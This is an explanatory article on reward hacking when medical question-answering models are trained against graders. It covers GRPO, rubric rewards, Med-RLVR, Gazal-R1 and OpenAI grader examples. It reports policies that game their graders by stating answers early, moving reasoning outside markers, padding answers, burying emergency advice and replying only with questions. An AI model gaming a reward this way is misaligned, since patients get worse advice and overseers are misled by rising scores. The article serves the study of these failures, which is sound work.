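# Reward hacking in reinforcement fine-tuning of medical question-answering models

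## How a medical model is trained against a grader, and what counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a system that learns from a score gets a higher score while the quality of its work stays the same or gets worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) includes examples that don't involve language models. In one, a boat in a racing game circled to pick up power-ups instead of following the course. In another, universities rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and rise in the rankings.

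Medical question-answering models are language models that answer health questions, from multiple-choice exam items to a parent's five-word message about a feverish baby. Developers can improve such a model by giving it good answers to imitate. Increasingly, they also use reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model writes several answers to each question, an automatic grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, lists medical diagnosis among the tasks that suit the method, though OpenAI is now winding down the platform the guide describes. Most published medical experiments use small open models, mainly from the Qwen family.

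Training pushes the model towards whatever the grader rewards. This would do little harm if the grader scored answers exactly as a careful physician would, but real graders are cheaper and less accurate.

### One training step

The model in training is called the policy, and the same model before reinforcement fine-tuning is the base model. Each training step starts with a batch of questions. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of clinical consultation, the policy gave 8 answers to each of 64 questions per step, 512 in all, and a run lasted 300 steps. The grading checklists had 20 to 30 items, so a single step needed roughly 10,000 to 15,000 yes-or-no verdicts. Nobody could hire physicians to give that many, so the grader is a program or another language model.

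Once the answers have grades, the algorithm has to decide which ones to encourage. The usual choice in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer only with the other answers to the same question. *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* and similar papers write the comparison as an "advantage". In the form that *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025) takes over from Shao and colleagues (2024), the advantage of answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ is

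$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

GRPO calculates an answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to estimate how well the policy should do on each question. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, so it doesn't need to train that network.

The algorithm then updates the policy's weights. For each sampled answer, it divides the answer's probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that generated it, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Maximising the result makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push the ratio far from 1 in a single update; *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* set the bounds at 0.20 below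 1 and 0.28 above it. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the base model. The penalty limits both good and bad drift, and several of the medical studies switch it off.

Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the gap between answers' scores. If half the answers in a group score 0.50 and the other half 0.51, the advantages are -1 and +1, the same as for scores of 0.1 and 0.9. A small but consistent quirk of the grader can therefore affect the update as much as a large difference in quality, at least on questions where nothing else separates the answers.

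*NGRPO* (2025) points out that every advantage is zero when all answers in a group receive the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from that question. For the same reason, OpenAI's guide advises that a model that always gets the minimum score or always gets the maximum score on a task will not benefit from reinforcement fine-tuning.

*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) also notes that the advantage depends only on the reward function's output. A dangerous sentence that the grader misses therefore has no effect on the advantage, and if it appears in a high-scoring answer, training can make the policy more likely to write it again.

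### Answer keys, source checkers and rubric judges

The simplest grader is an answer key. Each question has one correct option or one short correct diagnosis, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the model's final answer matches it and 0 otherwise. This works for exam questions and leaves little room for dispute about whether the final answer is correct, but it doesn't grade the reasoning that led to the answer.

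A source checker compares what the model wrote with a document. OpenAI's guide includes an example based on a fictional company's security policy. A language model receives the whole policy, a reference answer and the trained model's explanation, then scores the explanation from 0 to 1. An explanation that agrees with the policy gets 1, one that is partly right or speculative gets 0.5, and one that invents policy details gets 0. A medical version would use a clinical guideline or a journal abstract instead of the policy. In OpenAI's example, half of the reward comes from an exact match on a one-word verdict, so a single training run can combine an answer key with a source checker.

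Open-ended medical questions rarely have a one-word answer, so researchers grade the answers with rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria written for one question, and a language model judges whether an answer meets each of them. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions given to its judge. The judge receives the conversation and one criterion, and returns an explanation and a true-or-false verdict. A criterion with several parts counts as met only if every part holds, except that for lists beginning with "such as" or "including", one suitable example is enough. The judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* receives all the criteria in one prompt and returns only verdicts, without explanations. This is probably cheaper, but it leaves less evidence of why an answer earned its points.

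Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Rubrics as Rewards* that an answer key is formally a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1. This lets us treat all these graders alike. Each turns an answer into a number, called the proxy reward, which stands in for the quality the developers want.

### The weighted sum, and a patient with chest pain

A rubric produces a set of verdicts, and GRPO needs one number. The common solution is a normalised weighted sum. If criterion $k$ has the positive weight $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the judge finds it met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

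$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 and makes questions with long and short rubrics comparable. (Other schemes exist, such as one overall mark for the whole checklist or credit only for groups of criteria that hold together.)

In a made-up case that illustrates the formula, a man reports sudden, crushing chest pain and asks which antacid to take. The rubric has six criteria, and the policy tends to write one of two answers.

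| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call emergency services now | 5 | met | not met |
| Explains why a heart attack must be excluded | 3 | met | met |
| Says what to do while waiting | 2 | not met | met |
| Mentions other possible causes | 2 | not met | met |
| Recommends follow-up | 2 | not met | met |
| Gives lifestyle advice | 1 | not met | met |
| **Reward** | **15** | **8/15 = 0.53** | **10/15 = 0.67** |

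Answer A is short and tells him to call an ambulance, which is the advice he most needs. Answer B is a tidy overview of chest pain that leaves out that advice. B still scores two points higher, even though each weight looks sensible on its own and the emergency call is worth more than any other item.

Suppose the policy samples four answers, two like A and two like B. The mean reward is 9/15 and the standard deviation is 1/15. Each A gets an advantage of (8 - 9)/1 = -1 and each B gets (10 - 9)/1 = +1, so the update makes A less likely and B more likely. When B is rarer, its advantage is larger. With three As and one B, the B gets about +1.73 and each A about -0.58. A policy that rarely produces B-style answers can therefore move towards them quickly.

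Some rubrics also contain criteria with negative weights, which describe things an answer should avoid. There are two ways to bring them in. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give credit for avoiding them:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* subtracts them, divides by the positive weights alone, and sets any total below zero to zero:

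$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k}\right)$$

Suppose the chest-pain rubric had a seventh criterion with weight -4, "suggests taking an antacid and waiting to see whether the pain passes", and B did suggest that. Under the first formula, A would score 12/19 and B 10/19. Under the second, A would keep its 8/15 and B would drop to 6/15. A would now score higher than B under both formulas, so the advantages would change sign. For any one question, the two formulas differ only by a shift and a change of scale. GRPO's standardisation removes both, so the formulas train the policy identically unless the cut-off at zero changes a score.

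Medical training rubrics often have no negative weights. Li and colleagues tried penalties but dropped them. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 66.2 on a medical benchmark when trained on positive criteria only and 63.2 when penalties were included, a drop they attribute to the judge's poor accuracy in grading negative criteria. Gunjal and colleagues keep criteria for pitfalls but phrase them positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", and give them a weight of 0.9, compared with 1.0 for an essential criterion and 0.3 for an optional one. This has the same effect as Mahmoud and colleagues' formula.

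### HealthBench, RubricHub and MedQA

HealthBench, one of three datasets that recur in the experiments, consists of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Arora and colleagues published it in 2025. Researchers mostly use it as a test, but in one comparison Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 of its conversations and tested on a separate 1,000. A model's score on a conversation is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, including negative weights for penalties, divided by the sum of the positive weights. The benchmark score is the average over conversations.

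HealthBench has two layers of criteria. The example-specific criteria list what a good answer to one particular conversation should contain. The 34 physician-consensus criteria apply across conversations and cover broader matters, such as hedging, communication, asking for missing context, and whether an emergency referral is clear. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses a pool of 3,671 conversations for the consensus criteria and keeps those criteria out of training. It calls a model's score on the example-specific criteria "coverage" and its score on the consensus criteria "appropriateness". The difference matters for reward hacking because a policy can gain on coverage while it loses on appropriateness, and anyone who looks only at the headline score will see the gain but not the loss.

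A language model acting as judge usually produces both numbers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared its judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with physicians' labels on the consensus criteria. On an agreement scale where 1 is perfect, the judge scored 0.62 and the average physician 0.65. The judge therefore agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but physicians do not agree with each other especially well. On the criteria for complex responses, the judge did clearly worse than the average physician, scoring 0.45 against 0.57.

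RubricHub is the main source of medical training rubrics. Li and colleagues assembled about 110,000 questions, each with a rubric, and 27.1 per cent (roughly 30,000) are medical. Language models wrote the criteria in three stages. A model first drafted criteria with reference to a sample answer, so that they would fit the question. The pipeline then merged drafts from several models. Finally, a model compared two strong answers and added stricter criteria to distinguish them, because the policy learns nothing from a rubric that every good answer passes. The medical rubrics average more than 30 criteria.

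One sample rubric covers a patient whose foot, some weeks after ankle surgery, turns red when he puts it on the floor. Explaining the likely cause earns 10 points, and so does listing the warning signs that need urgent attention. Four further criteria, worth 26 points together, cover the physiology: blood pooling under gravity, healing and inflammation, a weakened muscle pump, and nerves that control the vessels. If anything, the invented chest-pain rubric gives the urgent item more weight than this real one does.

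MedQA (Jin and colleagues, 2021) is a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams, with 1,273 in the test set. It is scored with an answer key instead of rubrics, so a policy cannot raise its score by mentioning more things. This makes MedQA a useful outside check on a policy trained with rubrics. The check is narrow, though, because choosing the right exam answer is a different skill from telling a frightened person what to do next.

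### Defining reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true quality of what a policy $\pi$ produces, and $\tilde{J}(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$\tilde{J}(\pi) < \tilde{J}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) > J(\pi')$$

A proxy is hackable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from their true quality. The chest-pain rubric is hackable in this sense. A policy that always writes A has a proxy reward of 0.53 and one that always writes B has 0.67, but any emergency physician would prefer the first.

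Skalse and colleagues illustrate the same pattern with a cleaning robot. Cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 3 respectively, but the robot's reward counts each clean room as 1. The robot therefore scores higher for cleaning the attic and the bedroom (2 points) than for cleaning the kitchen alone (1 point), although the kitchen is worth more than the other two together. They conclude that leaving out details is safe only if the details do not add up to more than something that matters.

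Under this definition, Skalse and colleagues find that practically every proxy is hackable when they consider all possible policies, including those that act partly at random. The exceptions are a constant reward and one that ranks policies just as the true quality does. Nearly every grader anyone could build is therefore hackable, so the term does not tell us whether a particular training run went wrong.

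Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define when reward hacking has occurred. They require the proxy to correlate with true quality on the base policy's own behaviour, which excludes cases such as rewarding the exact opposite of what one wants. Hacking has occurred if optimising such a proxy produces a policy whose true quality is lower than the base policy's, so a policy that ends up mediocre but no worse than before does not count. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

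For medical training runs, it helps to define reward hacking as raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the intended quality unchanged or make it worse. Laidlaw and colleagues would not count gains that leave quality unchanged, but they are worth counting because developers publish them as progress. The definition also applies to part of a gain. As Mahmoud and colleagues stress, genuine improvement and exploitation of the grader's mistakes occur together while the reward rises. For example, a policy may learn to recognise heart attacks better and, in the same run, learn to append a paragraph on diet to every answer.

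Random grader noise is one of several things that can look like reward hacking. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, paraphrasing answers to 300 clinical cases without changing their meaning moved the reward by about one point out of 100. Such noise doesn't push the policy in any particular direction, and it mostly cancels over many samples. The grader's errors become a problem when they depend on something the policy can control. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, with those of a panel of stronger models on medical answers from a model before they trained it. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited a criterion in 10.3 per cent of verdicts and wrongly refused one in 6.8 per cent. These errors become reward hacking only if training makes the wrongly credited kind of answer more common.

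A medical error counts as reward hacking only if it is linked to the reward. A base model may recommend an antacid for crushing chest pain before it is trained against any grader, and the error may survive training because the model lacks the knowledge to correct it. It would be reward hacking if, for instance, the recommendation became more frequent because answers that contain it score higher.

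Benchmark overfitting is the problem most easily confused with reward hacking, and OpenAI's guide warns of both in the same sentence. An overfitted model has learned the particular questions, or the habits of one test, so its score drops on new questions under the same grader. A model that has hacked its reward keeps its high score on new questions because the grader still has the weakness it exploits. Its score drops only when someone measures quality in another way. A held-out set of questions, the standard precaution against overfitting, therefore doesn't help against hacking if the same grader marks it. OpenAI's platform keeps the three checkpoints (saved copies of the model) with the highest validation reward, which is a sound rule against overfitting but could well select the copies most affected by hacking.

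The remaining case is a real gain in skill, where the proxy reward and the intended quality rise together. Distinguishing this from hacking requires a second measurement that the policy did not train on. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three frontier models from different companies as reference judges, which grade the same answers on the same rubrics but never supply the training reward. If scores rise under the training grader but not under the panel, the grader's mistakes probably explain the gain. This comparison cannot show whether the rubrics are good, since the grader and the panel both use them. Testing the rubrics requires a judge to compare the answers without them, or with criteria from another source.

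### A more complete answer that is harder to use

The definition is easy to apply to answer B, which leaves out the advice to call an ambulance. It is harder to apply to an answer C that meets all six criteria and scores 15/15, but gives that advice two-thirds of the way down, after discussing reflux, muscle strain and panic attacks. Nothing in C is false, and a patient who reads to the end learns more from it than from A.

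Policies do learn to bury urgent advice in long answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a policy trained on a weighted-sum rubric answered one emergency with 2,165 characters of text before the first instruction to call 911. It answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters, or several pages, and failed both of the criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

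One can object that this is not reward hacking but only a different balance between two good things. The study partly supports this objection, since it describes the untrained model's answers as conservative ones that fit the situation well but miss most of what the rubrics list. Also, in tasks where breadth is the goal, such as answering a scholarly research question, a longer and fuller answer is better.

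Under this definition, whether C counts as reward hacking depends on the intended quality. As a reference article on chest pain, C is an improvement. But a man who may be having a heart attack needs to reach the instruction quickly, and C gained its extra points by making that take longer. In that setting it counts as reward hacking, even though it really does meet every criterion. Where usability and completeness both matter and nobody has decided how to weigh them, "trade-off" is the fairer word, and a study should report scores for both.

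It is therefore important to choose the measure of quality before training and keep it separate from the reward. Otherwise, researchers can label almost any disappointing result as hacking afterwards, or defend almost any hack as a matter of taste. The fever case is fairly convincing in this respect because the physicians' criteria predate the policy.

Reward hacking does not require the model to intend anything. Skalse and colleagues define it by comparing two rankings of policies, without reference to goals or beliefs. Their examples include an evolved electronic circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of producing its own oscillation, though a circuit has no intentions. GRPO does not require intent either. If the policy samples some answers like A and some like B, and B scores higher, the update makes B more probable, even if the policy contains no representation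 of the grader. A model that reasoned explicitly about how to get a high score from its grader would raise separate questions about honesty, but the patient with chest pain would get the same bad advice in either case.

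## Graders that check only the final answer

A grader that only compares the final answer with an answer key does not check the reasoning, which a clinician would want to read before acting on the answer. A lucky guess therefore receives the same reward as a diagnosis that the model worked out from the symptoms. The grader also does not check the layout of the response unless developers add a format check.

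### How much reward guessing earns

Suppose a policy knows nothing about a question with four options and picks one at random. Each sample is right with probability 1/4, so the chance that a group of eight samples contains at least one correct answer is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^8 \approx 0.90$$

Nine groups in ten therefore contain a correct answer even though the policy has no relevant knowledge. The rewards in such a group almost always differ, so GRPO calculates non-zero advantages. If exactly one sample is right, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the other seven gets -0.38. The update then makes the whole lucky response more likely, including the reasoning before the answer letter.

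Most of this cancels out over many questions, as random grader noise does, with two exceptions. When training repeats a question, the same letter is rewarded each time, so the policy can memorise it. Any habit that beats chance also earns reward consistently, whether or not it is medically sound. For example, a policy that matches a keyword in the case to a keyword in an option might be right 40 per cent of the time, and it would earn as much reward as careful reasoning with the same success rate.

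In its general guide to reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI advises developers to make tasks "guess-proof", because a model that reaches the right answer by an incorrect process makes the training signal too noisy. It suggests splitting broad classes into subclasses or turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. Adding more answer options reduces lucky guesses only slowly. With ten options, at least one of eight random guesses is still correct 57 per cent of the time.

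Reinforcement fine-tuning needs a model that already has some skill at the task, and multiple-choice questions can also hide a lack of that skill. A model with no medical knowledge gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, so it looks ready for training.

### Med-RLVR and its six stages

*Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could learn medical reasoning from an answer key alone. It used reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model using a program that checks its answers. The starting model, Qwen2.5-3B, had 3 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions. It was trained for ten passes through 10,178 MedQA exam questions, which came with the correct letters but no worked explanations. The questions were from the original version of MedQA, which has more than four options per question.

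The prompt asked for reasoning between one pair of markers and the chosen letter between another pair. A program then assigned the reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the format is valid and the letter is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if the format is valid and the letter is right} \end{cases}$$

The algorithm was PPO with a KL penalty.

Zhang and colleagues divide the run into six stages. At first the policy wrote short answers and did not use the markers. It then adopted the format but wrote too much, and in the third stage it reasoned concisely inside the thinking section. They class the fourth and fifth stages as reward hacking. In the fourth, the policy stated the answer at the start of the thinking section and gave much less reasoning. For a man with itchy, watery eyes, it wrote only that the most appropriate treatment was ketotifen eye drops, and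 then gave the answer letter. In the fifth, it wrote long step-by-step reasoning before the opening marker and put only the conclusion inside the thinking section. By the sixth stage the reasoning was back inside the thinking section, though some responses still showed reward hacking.

The program doesn't reward brevity, so it isn't obvious why announcing the answer early should raise the reward. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the options in the prompt narrow the choice so much that the policy can find the right letter by a shortcut. If so, written reasoning adds little to accuracy on these questions, and the reward does nothing to preserve it. The KL penalty may also have contributed, since it applies to every token (a word or fragment of a word) and a longer response can therefore incur a larger penalty.

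Zhang and colleagues tried two penalties, both with poor results. When they penalised wrong answers, accuracy fell slightly and early answers became more common. Penalising wrong answers can discourage guessing only if the model may decline to answer, and this reward gave no credit for declining. When they penalised early answers directly, the policy switched to other wordings that revealed the answer just as early. They saw similar patterns in the larger Qwen2.5-7B.

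Even in the third stage, where the policy behaves best, its reasoning can be poor. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a man with hypertension and asthma has acute chest pain, and the question asks which drug to add to aspirin. The policy picks clopidogrel, a standard choice. But its reasoning also recommends beta-blockers, then rejects propranolol, a beta-blocker, because it suits stable angina. The reasoning never mentions the asthma, although propranolol can trigger asthma attacks. The grader misses these flaws because it checks only the letter of the chosen answer.

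Med-RLVR's main positive result is that its model scored about 8 percentage points higher than a supervised fine-tuned model on questions from outside the training data. Both models started from the same Qwen model and trained on the same MedQA questions, but supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate given answers. The test was the 818-question health subset of MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, so the gain amounts to about 65 more correct answers. On MedQA's own test set, the two models did about equally well.

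The 8-point gain is over that supervised model, not the untrained one. The supervised model answered with a letter alone, while Med-RLVR wrote reasoning first, so the two differ in both training method and style of answering. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the supervised model probably relied on shortcuts and that Med-RLVR's reasoning generalises better. That may be right, but a supervised model that also reasons would be a fairer comparison. The gain also doesn't rule out reward hacking, because a policy can become better at choosing letters while its written reasoning becomes less useful.

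### Penalties for two shortcuts

Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried to remove the two behaviours from Med-RLVR that count as hacking: giving the answer without reasoning, and putting the reasoning outside its markers. Their reward subtracts a penalty for each:

$$R = w_b R_{\text{binary}} - w_a P_{\text{answer}} - w_s P_{\text{structural}}$$

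The weights are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3 in that order. The binary part gives 1 for a correct letter in the correct format, 0 for a wrong letter in the correct format, and -1 for a wrong letter in a wrong format. The published definition doesn't specify the reward for a correct letter in a wrong format, the combination that a successful format exploit produces.

The first penalty relies on a list of phrases that give the answer away, such as "the correct answer is". A small language model converts each phrase $l_i$, and the text $t$ of the thinking section, into a list of numbers called an embedding, $E$. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how closely they align. The penalty is the highest similarity to any listed phrase, provided it exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

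$$S = \max_i \, \cos\big(E(t), E(l_i)\big), \qquad P_{\text{answer}} = \begin{cases} S & \text{if } S > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second penalty counts the words before the thinking section and charges a fixed amount $\lambda$ if there are too many:

$$P_{\text{structural}} = \begin{cases} \lambda & \text{if the word count exceeds the limit} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

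Suppose a response has the correct letter and a thinking section with a similarity of 0.8 to a listed phrase. Its reward is 1 - 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. A response with thorough reasoning and the wrong letter gets 0. The penalty therefore favours reasoning only when both responses have the correct letter or both have a wrong one.

The penalty may not even make the shortcut less common. Bin Tarek and Beheshti trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm, and compared each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward. If the policy gets about 40 per cent of questions right, that estimate should be around 0.4 or lower. A reward of 0.6 is still above that, so the update makes the shortcut more likely, though less strongly than it would without the penalty.

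The experiments trained two small models, Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for one pass over 1,000 four-option MedQA questions and tested them on 200 questions from each of two benchmarks. In the table, "answer key" means supervised fine-tuning and an answer-key reward without the new penalties. The violation rate is the share of responses that either detector flags.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | MedQA violations | MMLU-Pro Health accuracy | MMLU-Pro Health violations |
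|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Llama, answer key | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Llama, with penalties | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Qwen, answer key | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Qwen, with penalties | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Qwen's violations dropped from 23 to 5 per cent on MedQA and from 45 to 20 per cent on MMLU-Pro Health, with no loss of accuracy. However, part of the improvement over the untrained model came from learning the format. Random guessing would score 0.25 on four-option questions, so the untrained model's accuracy of 0.10 suggests that the program couldn't find a letter in many of its responses.

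For Llama, the penalties roughly halved the violation rate on MedQA but left it above the untrained model's. On MMLU-Pro Health, the version with penalties had the lowest accuracy and the most violations of the three. With 200 questions, the difference between 0.41 and 0.42 is two answers.

When Bin Tarek and Beheshti varied the detection thresholds, the version without penalties broke the word limit in 13 per cent of responses but gave early answers in at most 1 per cent. With penalties, the rates were 2 per cent and 0. Nearly all of the improvement in that test came from fewer responses breaking the word limit, because there were almost no early answers for the more elaborate penalty to reduce. The same detectors set the penalties and measured the violation rates, so a policy that had learned to reveal the answer early in wording the detectors did not list would appear to have stopped doing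 it.

The study's two independent checks don't settle this. GPT-4o and MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, scored responses to 50 questions, but their scores hardly agreed. The correlations between them ranged from -0.19 to 0.06 across format, reasoning quality, reward hacking and early answers.

Fifteen people also gave 150 judgements on pairs of responses, choosing the one with better format and clearer reasoning, or "both" or "neither". Bin Tarek and Beheshti report that people chose the penalised Llama's response more than five times as often as the untrained Llama's. The untrained Llama had fewer violations on MedQA by their own measure, so the preference is weak evidence of what the penalties added. The reported preference is also inconsistent with their chi-square value of 13.36 against an even split among the four choices, because a five-to-one preference among 150 judgements would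 give at least 27.

### Padding and false reasoning in Gazal-R1

In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) used a much larger model, Qwen3 32B. They first trained it on worked medical examples, then applied GRPO to a random tenth of about 320,000 biomedical instructions, using only multiple-choice questions. The main reward depended on whether the model's answer matched the answer key, and other terms covered format and length.

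The length term in Gazal-R1's reward led the model to repeat itself. The term gave more reward to short responses when the answer was right and to long ones when it was wrong, to encourage further exploration of hard questions. A policy that is likely to be wrong can therefore recover some reward by writing more, and repeating phrases is an easy way to do that.

Adly and colleagues responded with a penalty on repeated three-word sequences. A five-word phrase written ten times contains 48 such sequences, only 5 of them distinct. The penalty easily catches this kind of repetition, but it would miss padding that repeats the same point in new words.

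An earlier attempt penalised very long responses. The average length dropped from 1,428 tokens to 245, then rose to 465. Some of the shorter responses were badly written and seemed to contain invented facts.

Adly and colleagues also report that their model could reach the correct answer choice through illogical or factually wrong reasoning, which they regard as a basic limit of outcome-based rewards. They don't say how often their own model did this. They recommend grading each reasoning step instead, which requires a more capable grader than an answer key.

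Reinforcement fine-tuning changed Gazal-R1's exam scores only slightly. Accuracy rose from 86.9 to 87.1 per cent on MedQA, and by 2.3 and 2.0 points on two other benchmarks. On MedMCQA, a set of mostly short factual questions, it fell from 72.3 to 71.9 per cent. Adly and colleagues attribute this drop partly to reward hacking, arguing that human preferences favour long explanations. This argument doesn't fit their method, which used no human preferences and gave extra reward for short correct responses. The 0.4-point drop could also be due to chance.

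### Free-text answers compared with a reference

OpenAI advises asking for a phrase instead of a letter, which makes guessing much harder. Phrases are also harder to grade, because correct answers can be worded differently. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes three graders for one medical task and a failure with the second.

The task gives o4-mini, a reasoning model, a short patient case and asks for exactly one phrase, the most likely outcome or phenomenon. OpenAI used 100 cases for training and 100 for testing. The first grader compared text, giving 85 per cent of the weight to overlap between words and 15 per cent to an exact match. Before training, o4-mini scored about 0.58 on the training cases. The grader gave "gallstone ileus" only 0.82 because the reference had a space in "gall stone", but gave "hypopituitarism" 0.48 when the answer was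 a pituitary adenoma, apparently because the words look alike. The reward stagnated in a first training run.

The second grader was GPT-4.1 with a points scheme. An exact match added 0.15, a clinical synonym 0.35, a diagnosis in the same disease family 0.35, and a partial overlap of terms 0.15. A completely unrelated answer lost 0.10. Points added up to a maximum of 1, and the scheme did not penalize extra text.

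The policy learned to pad its answers with extra treatments and details. When the reference answer was "aspirin", it might write a dose of chewable aspirin plus nitroglycerin. When the reference answer was to continue unfractionated heparin, it added warfarin, a duration and a target range for a blood test. Scores rose by as much as 20 to 30 percentage points, but OpenAI says clinical accuracy did not improve.

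This failure occurred partly because GPT-4.1 received the reference and the policy's answer but not the instruction to write one phrase, so it had no basis for penalizing a paragraph-long answer. Padding also lets the policy guess again, since a response that lists several treatments is more likely to include the right one.

OpenAI then wrote a third grader, again using GPT-4.1. It sorts each answer into one of six levels $L$, from an exact concept or accepted synonym down to an unrelated term, and calculates

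$$R = 0.90\, c_L + 0.10\, s + m$$

The clinical score $c_L$ takes the values 1.00, 0.85, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10 and 0 from the best level to the worst. The text similarity $s$ depends on how many single-character edits separate the answer from the reference. The term $m$ subtracts 0.05 if the answer omits an important word such as "acute" or "left". The result stays between 0 and 1, and an unrelated answer always gets 0. For example, answering "Crohn disease" when the reference is "ulcerative colitis" earns 0.308.

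One of the worked examples in the prompt contradicts the scoring formula. It gives "pancreatitis" a score of 0.843 when the reference is "acute pancreatitis", but the formula deducts a further 0.05 for the missing "acute", which would leave 0.793.

This scheme still doesn't directly penalize padding. Extra text lowers $s$, but this affects at most a tenth of the score. The response with chewable aspirin and nitroglycerin would have a text similarity of about 0.15 to "aspirin". It would earn about 0.91 if GPT-4.1 placed it in the top level and about 0.78 in the second. OpenAI acknowledges that some verbosity returned. One answer correctly named acute rheumatic fever, then added its cause and immune mechanism.

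After training, o4-mini averaged 0.719 over three runs on the test cases, compared with 0.667 before training and 0.678 for o3, a larger model. OpenAI describes the gain as about 5 points in accuracy. The same grader produced the training reward and these scores, so a new way of exploiting it would look just like a clinical improvement. The scores are also noisy, as the three o3 runs on the same 100 cases ranged from 0.649 to 0.714.

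The guide's second measure doesn't resolve the question. OpenAI notes that the score from the original text comparison hardly improved, which it considers normal because that grader rewards wording. It also presents a histogram as evidence of stronger medical reasoning. But the individual scores printed from the same data match the text comparison's formula, not the final grader's, so the histogram probably shows scores for wording too. OpenAI used o3 to check the grader and says that review by domain experts is essential.

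### A grader that rewards questions

*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Conversational Reasoning with the OpenAI API*, a second guide from OpenAI (2025), starts from a single HealthBench criterion, which requires a response to seek further information by asking follow-up questions or suggesting what else would help. GPT-4.1 met this criterion in 9 of 53 conversations.

OpenAI used GPT-5 to write 20 short messages about minor matters such as sleep and exercise, then trained o4-mini on 12 of them and kept 4 for validation and 4 for testing. The grader, also o4-mini, read the conversation and the reply and returned a score from 0 to 1 for asking targeted questions, choosing the most informative ones, and being concise. In its two worked examples, both about a trip to Japan, a reply that asked about cities, dates and flights scored 1.0, and one that supplied an itinerary scored 0.

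The guide shows four pairs of replies from the original and trained models but reports no scores after training. None of the trained model's four replies contains an answer. When asked how many rest days a beginner needs each week, the original model recommended at least two and explained why. The trained model asked five questions, starting with whether the user meant rest days from an exercise programme. When asked about protein shakes, the original model explained that timing matters less than total daily protein, while the trained model again replied only with questions.

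OpenAI presents this as the intended result, and doctors do often need more information before giving advice. But the grader had no criterion for helping the user, and its examples gave full marks for withholding an answer. HealthBench combines the grader's only criterion with others that reward useful content. When a question has a sensible general answer, replying only with questions raises the reward but makes the reply less helpful, which fits the definition of reward hacking.

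### OpenAI's retirement timetable

Developers can probably no longer repeat these two recipes on OpenAI's service. OpenAI's general guide lists o4-mini as the only model available for reinforcement fine-tuning. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on 23 October 2026. The November version no longer lists o4-mini among upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that the shutdown went ahead as planned. It also gives the dates for fine-tuning jobs and for GPT-4.1, the model used in the medical graders.

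| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | No new fine-tuning jobs for organisations that have never run one |
| 2 July 2026 | No new jobs for organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 23 October 2026 | Shutdown of o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions |
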